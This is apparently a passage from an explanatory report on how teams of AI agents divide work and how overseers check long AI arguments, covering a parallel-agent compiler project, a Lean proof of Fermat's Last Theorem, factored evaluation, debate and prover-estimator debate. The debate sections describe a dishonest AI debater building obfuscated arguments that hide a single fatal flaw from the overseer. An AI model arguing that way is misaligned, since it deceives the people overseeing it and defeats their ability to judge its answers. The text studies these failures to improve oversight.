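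The kinds of failure also depend on the structure of the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each have private information and act for different people. Three of the older failure types, including restarted conversations and repeated steps, require a shared process and so do not arise there. But private information makes new types possible. Designers who isolate workers from one another can therefore expect different kinds of failure but not necessarily fewer failures.

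### Sixteen agents and one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though it relies on an existing compiler for one small part.

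The team had no manager. Each agent chose a problem and claimed it by creating a file in a shared folder, so that two agents wouldn't take the same one. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so adding agents made no difference.

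Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. A new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler handled both, so the agents also had to search for these interactions.

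The agents could do the programming, but a person found the division that let them work in parallel. The solution also required a correct version of everything outside the part under test. Someone checking a new argument or writing a novel has no finished copy to compare with, so the faulty part is harder to find.

### Teams that write formal proofs

Formal mathematics suits this kind of division unusually well. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reported that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

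After moving to a platform with a shared graph of theorem statements, the agents succeeded in 11 days. An agent could take an unproved statement and prove it, relying if necessary on simpler statements that others would prove. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems. A theorem's statement is a nearly perfect summary, so very little is lost when one agent hands a result to another. Anyone who uses the theorem needs only the statement, and Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it.

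However, Lean can't establish whether a statement is true until there is a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. These agents did better than the second-level reviewers in Xie and colleagues' test, perhaps because one calculation can settle a disagreement in mathematics.

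The agents still produced duplicates because they worked separately. According to Anthropic, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files. The agents also misjudged the size of some tasks. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours because an agent had already proved the hard part for another purpose. They were following a published human proof, so they didn't have to work out the main division of the problem themselves.

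A shared plan can also deteriorate as a project grows. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in large Lean projects the statements drift from their intended meaning, and repairs in one place damage work elsewhere. In their two-level system, LeanMarathon, a coordinator directs four kinds of agents, which write, check, prove and repair the shared plan. The system has the statements reviewed before any agents start on the proofs, which should prevent some wasted effort on proving wrong statements.

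People designed the structure in these projects. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a structure developed through training instead. One copy of a model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight more copies, and all of them received the same reward for what they achieved before a deadline. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11% during training. The leads became the main channels of information in their teams.

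An organisation with eight hires scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent, but organisations did not help on coding benchmarks. Much of the benefit came from extra computation. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent that could write as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, but took about three times as long. As in Radner's model, the main advantage of more workers was a shorter delay.

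### Open problems solved from a single prompt

The strongest recent evidence against the need for an imposed division also comes from mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 6, 2026), OpenAI announced many new results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. Almost all came from one agent given one prompt.

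Nobody had to break these problems into small questions or assign them to separate workers. A trained model starts with many of the necessary concepts, unlike the student in Stuhlmüller's textbook example. Decomposition was meant partly to make up for workers who had little time and knew little about the task, and this model needed much less of that help.

OpenAI used a large team of agents on at least one very hard problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which it solved in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, one agent would need about a century to do the same amount of computing. A team can therefore be useful just because it saves time. The figures don't show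 whether the agents worked on different parts of the proof or mostly made separate attempts, or whether one agent could have found the proof with enough time.

A single prompt may also contain a lot of structure. When OpenAI released the prompt behind an earlier proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort.

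It is also unknown what the model did after it received each prompt in the October release. It may have divided the problem into intermediate results and worked on them separately, cleared its context and continued from notes, or followed one long line of thought in which each step depended on everything before it. If it divided the problems, models can find good divisions themselves, which Wentworth considered the hard part. If it relied on long, connected reasoning, a tree of workers that each see only a small piece might be unable to solve the same problems.

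## Checking long arguments piece by piece

A person who could not have solved a problem may have to divide a model's answer into parts to check it, even if the model solved the problem without dividing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell by reading it whether it will run. Methods for supervising such a model try to replace the hard judgement with easier ones that people make reliably. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the hope that people can trace every answer they rely on back to something a person fully understood.

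Checking an argument should be easier to divide into parts than solving a problem. A solver has to decide how to divide the problem before knowing the answer, while a checker starts with a finished argument and can ask the model that wrote it to set out the steps. If the steps are written in Lean, a computer can check them all. For most arguments about medicine, business or policy, people or models have to judge the steps, and this works only if a bad argument contains a step that looks bad to them.

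### Judges who each see one step

Ought (2020) tried this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. William Saunders and colleagues asked an expert to read a whole review and write a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations against each step.

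The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, while others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the claim. Saunders and colleagues called this factored evaluation. They compared it with two simpler versions, in which judges saw either the main claim alone or the main claim with quotations but no subclaims.

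| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69% is a modest gain. Saunders and colleagues also chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the results. With a more ordinary rule, the full version was right 59% of the time. The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that the subclaims helped, and some judges in the full version had more text to read.

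The rule behind the 69% in effect rejected a claim if any judge gave any step a probability below about 23%. Each claim received about 32 judgements, so this is an extreme case of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which every screener has to approve. The rule let through only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, because people often disagreed widely about the same step. The arguments had about four steps on average, so each step of a true claim passed roughly 81% of the time. If steps pass independently at that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

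### Flaws inside a step and flaws between steps

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach a global audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none mentioned pleasure in the spread of its politics. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw lay within a single step, and the judges missed it even though they could see the claim and all the subclaims. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as replies. Ought suggested smaller steps, better training for judges and rebuttals in the expert's own words.

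Better judges would not have helped with another claim, that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and each side could quote only 200. A careful judge of that step would reasonably find the claim likely, even though a careful reader of the whole review would see how the quotations fitted with the rest of the text and reject it.

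Similar flaws appear in debate, where the judge follows only one line of argument. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained that amplification hands out all the subtasks, whereas in debate two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated physics questions this way and how they changed the rules in response.

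Sometimes every claim in an argument was correct, but together the claims were misleading. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent separately dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also use a word in one sense early on and another later. For models, Barnes and Christiano address this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

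A third difficulty arose when the answers to two questions depended on each other. An honest debater may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each claim a 50% chance doesn't show that they conflict. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true and that the second has no chance if the first is true.

All three remedies turn a relation between parts into a new question that someone can judge. But a debater has to suspect the relation first, because checking every pair of parts is impractical, as it was for the clauses of a long contract.

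### An argument in which nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found no solution to another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can defend a false answer with an argument whose fatal flaw neither debater can find.

Suppose the false answer is F. The dishonest debater picks a related statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. The debater then offers two steps, first that A is true, and second that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is true, the second step fails because F is false. If A is false, the first step fails, but the second holds because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The debater can split each step again in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, only one of them is wrong, and nobody knows which.

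Suppose a flawed argument has 100 steps, and each would take a long investigation to check. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but can only tell the overseer that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. In both cases, each step looks 99% likely to be right, one debater vouches for the whole argument, and the other insists that it contains an error.

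Suppose the overseer initially thinks the two cases are equally likely and has time to check ten randomly chosen steps. Ten steps of the flawed argument contain no error 90% of the time, so finding none raises the chance that the argument is sound only from 50% to 53%. The chance is 67% after 50 clean steps and reaches 99% after 99.

An overseer who knows only the estimates for the individual steps can't work out how likely the whole argument is to be correct, because that also depends on how the errors are related. If errors are independent, the whole argument is correct 37% of the time, like the earlier 100-step task. If exactly one step is wrong every time, the argument is never correct, and if the steps are always right or wrong together, it is correct 99% of the time.

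A manager is in the same position if 100 departments each report, honestly, that their part of a plan is almost certainly fine. Garicano's hierarchy relies on workers passing up the problems they can't solve, but here nobody has noticed a problem to pass up. In Wentworth's account of a large tree, a report has to be unusually persuasive to reach the top, which isn't true of these reports. A firm may find out that the plan was bad when the firm loses money, but someone deciding whether to reward a model for recommending the plan may have to judge it before then.

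Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that a dishonest debater claims is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, so the honest debater can't say which claim is false. A judge might learn to distrust this trick. The honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because both were long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments had reached around 30 steps with less than half of each written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

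The earlier result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes the debaters can find every flaw. Writing out the whole argument for inspection works if the argument is short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together could make it wrong. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. A reply below their post explains that amplification has the same weakness. A tree can include subquestions that the model can't answer, and an overseer can't always tell such a tree from a good one without examining every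 branch.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward that is more likely the closer this estimate is to its answer.
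2. The prover states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the original question than the estimator gave before, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
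5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two models repeat the process with that subclaim and larger rewards. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and this judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The 100-step argument shows why this can work. Suppose the argument is flawed and the estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being right. The prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If the step is right, the prover gains 0.01. One time in 100, the prover picks the wrong step by accident and loses 0.99. On average it gains nothing. If the argument is sound, an estimator that rejects it completely must assign doubts that add up to at least 100%, so at least one step must have 1% doubt or more. The prover can pick that step and gain at least 0.01 every time. The prover's average reward therefore distinguishes the two arguments, although no single debate does.

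A gain of 0.01 is a weak training signal, though, and it weakens as the argument gets longer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a stability condition. A division of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion wrong every time.

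The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and ρ depends on how many subclaims each claim rests on and how many of them it needs. If every claim rests on three true subclaims and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5. Seven levels then contain 2,187 claims at the bottom, but 1.5⁷ is about 17. If every claim rests on two subclaims and needs both, ρ is 2. Seven levels then give 2⁷ = 128, which is also the number of steps at the bottom, so the method has no real advantage over checking every step.

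Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover can expect at least a certain minimum reward, whatever the estimator does, if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and uses a stable division. They also proved that for any prover, there is an estimator with limited extra computation that holds the prover's average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore earns the most by being right. The second result holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can locate their flaws. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

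The method excludes sound arguments if every division the prover can find is unstable. A long mathematical proof is the clearest case, since one wrong step can ruin it. The prover loses on average when it uses such an argument, even if it is correct and both models can give the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones, and they suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims. The method also excludes answers that the model reached without being able to assess the subclaims.

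The method also has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's work grows as q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The July 2026 revision still leaves experiments with language models to future work.

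### Whether anyone can judge the smallest parts

All these methods end with a person or model judging a small question. Sometimes an expert is right to be confident in an answer but can't break the reasons into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano thought this was common, because experts rely on concepts and instincts that come from seeing many examples.

Choosing which research to pursue is probably a judgement of this kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each of 92 pairs, a model had to pick the proposal that a researcher had scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the original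 researcher's preference 77% of the time.

Even the researchers agreed this often only on selected pairs. Baig and colleagues had them score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements with a partner and then revise their scores. The table shows how often they agreed with researchers who were not in the same discussion.

| | Any level of confidence | Strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
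| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion helped only when researchers also reported strong confidence. The 68% figure comes from just 65 comparisons, and it rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues included pairs of proposals on different topics and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. In the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, a mistake a second reader can correct. Another 44% came from differing expectations about how a technique would work or differing views of what matters in research. Splitting the question further might reveal these differences but would not settle them.

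Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Almost all the other models scored too close to chance to rule out guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

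Models did much better in a test that let them see the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing time. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the difference could have several causes. But a model that sees results can correct a poor first choice, whereas a judge in TASTE sees only the proposal. So when a small part of an argument leads to a prediction, an overseer may do better to test it than to ask another judge.
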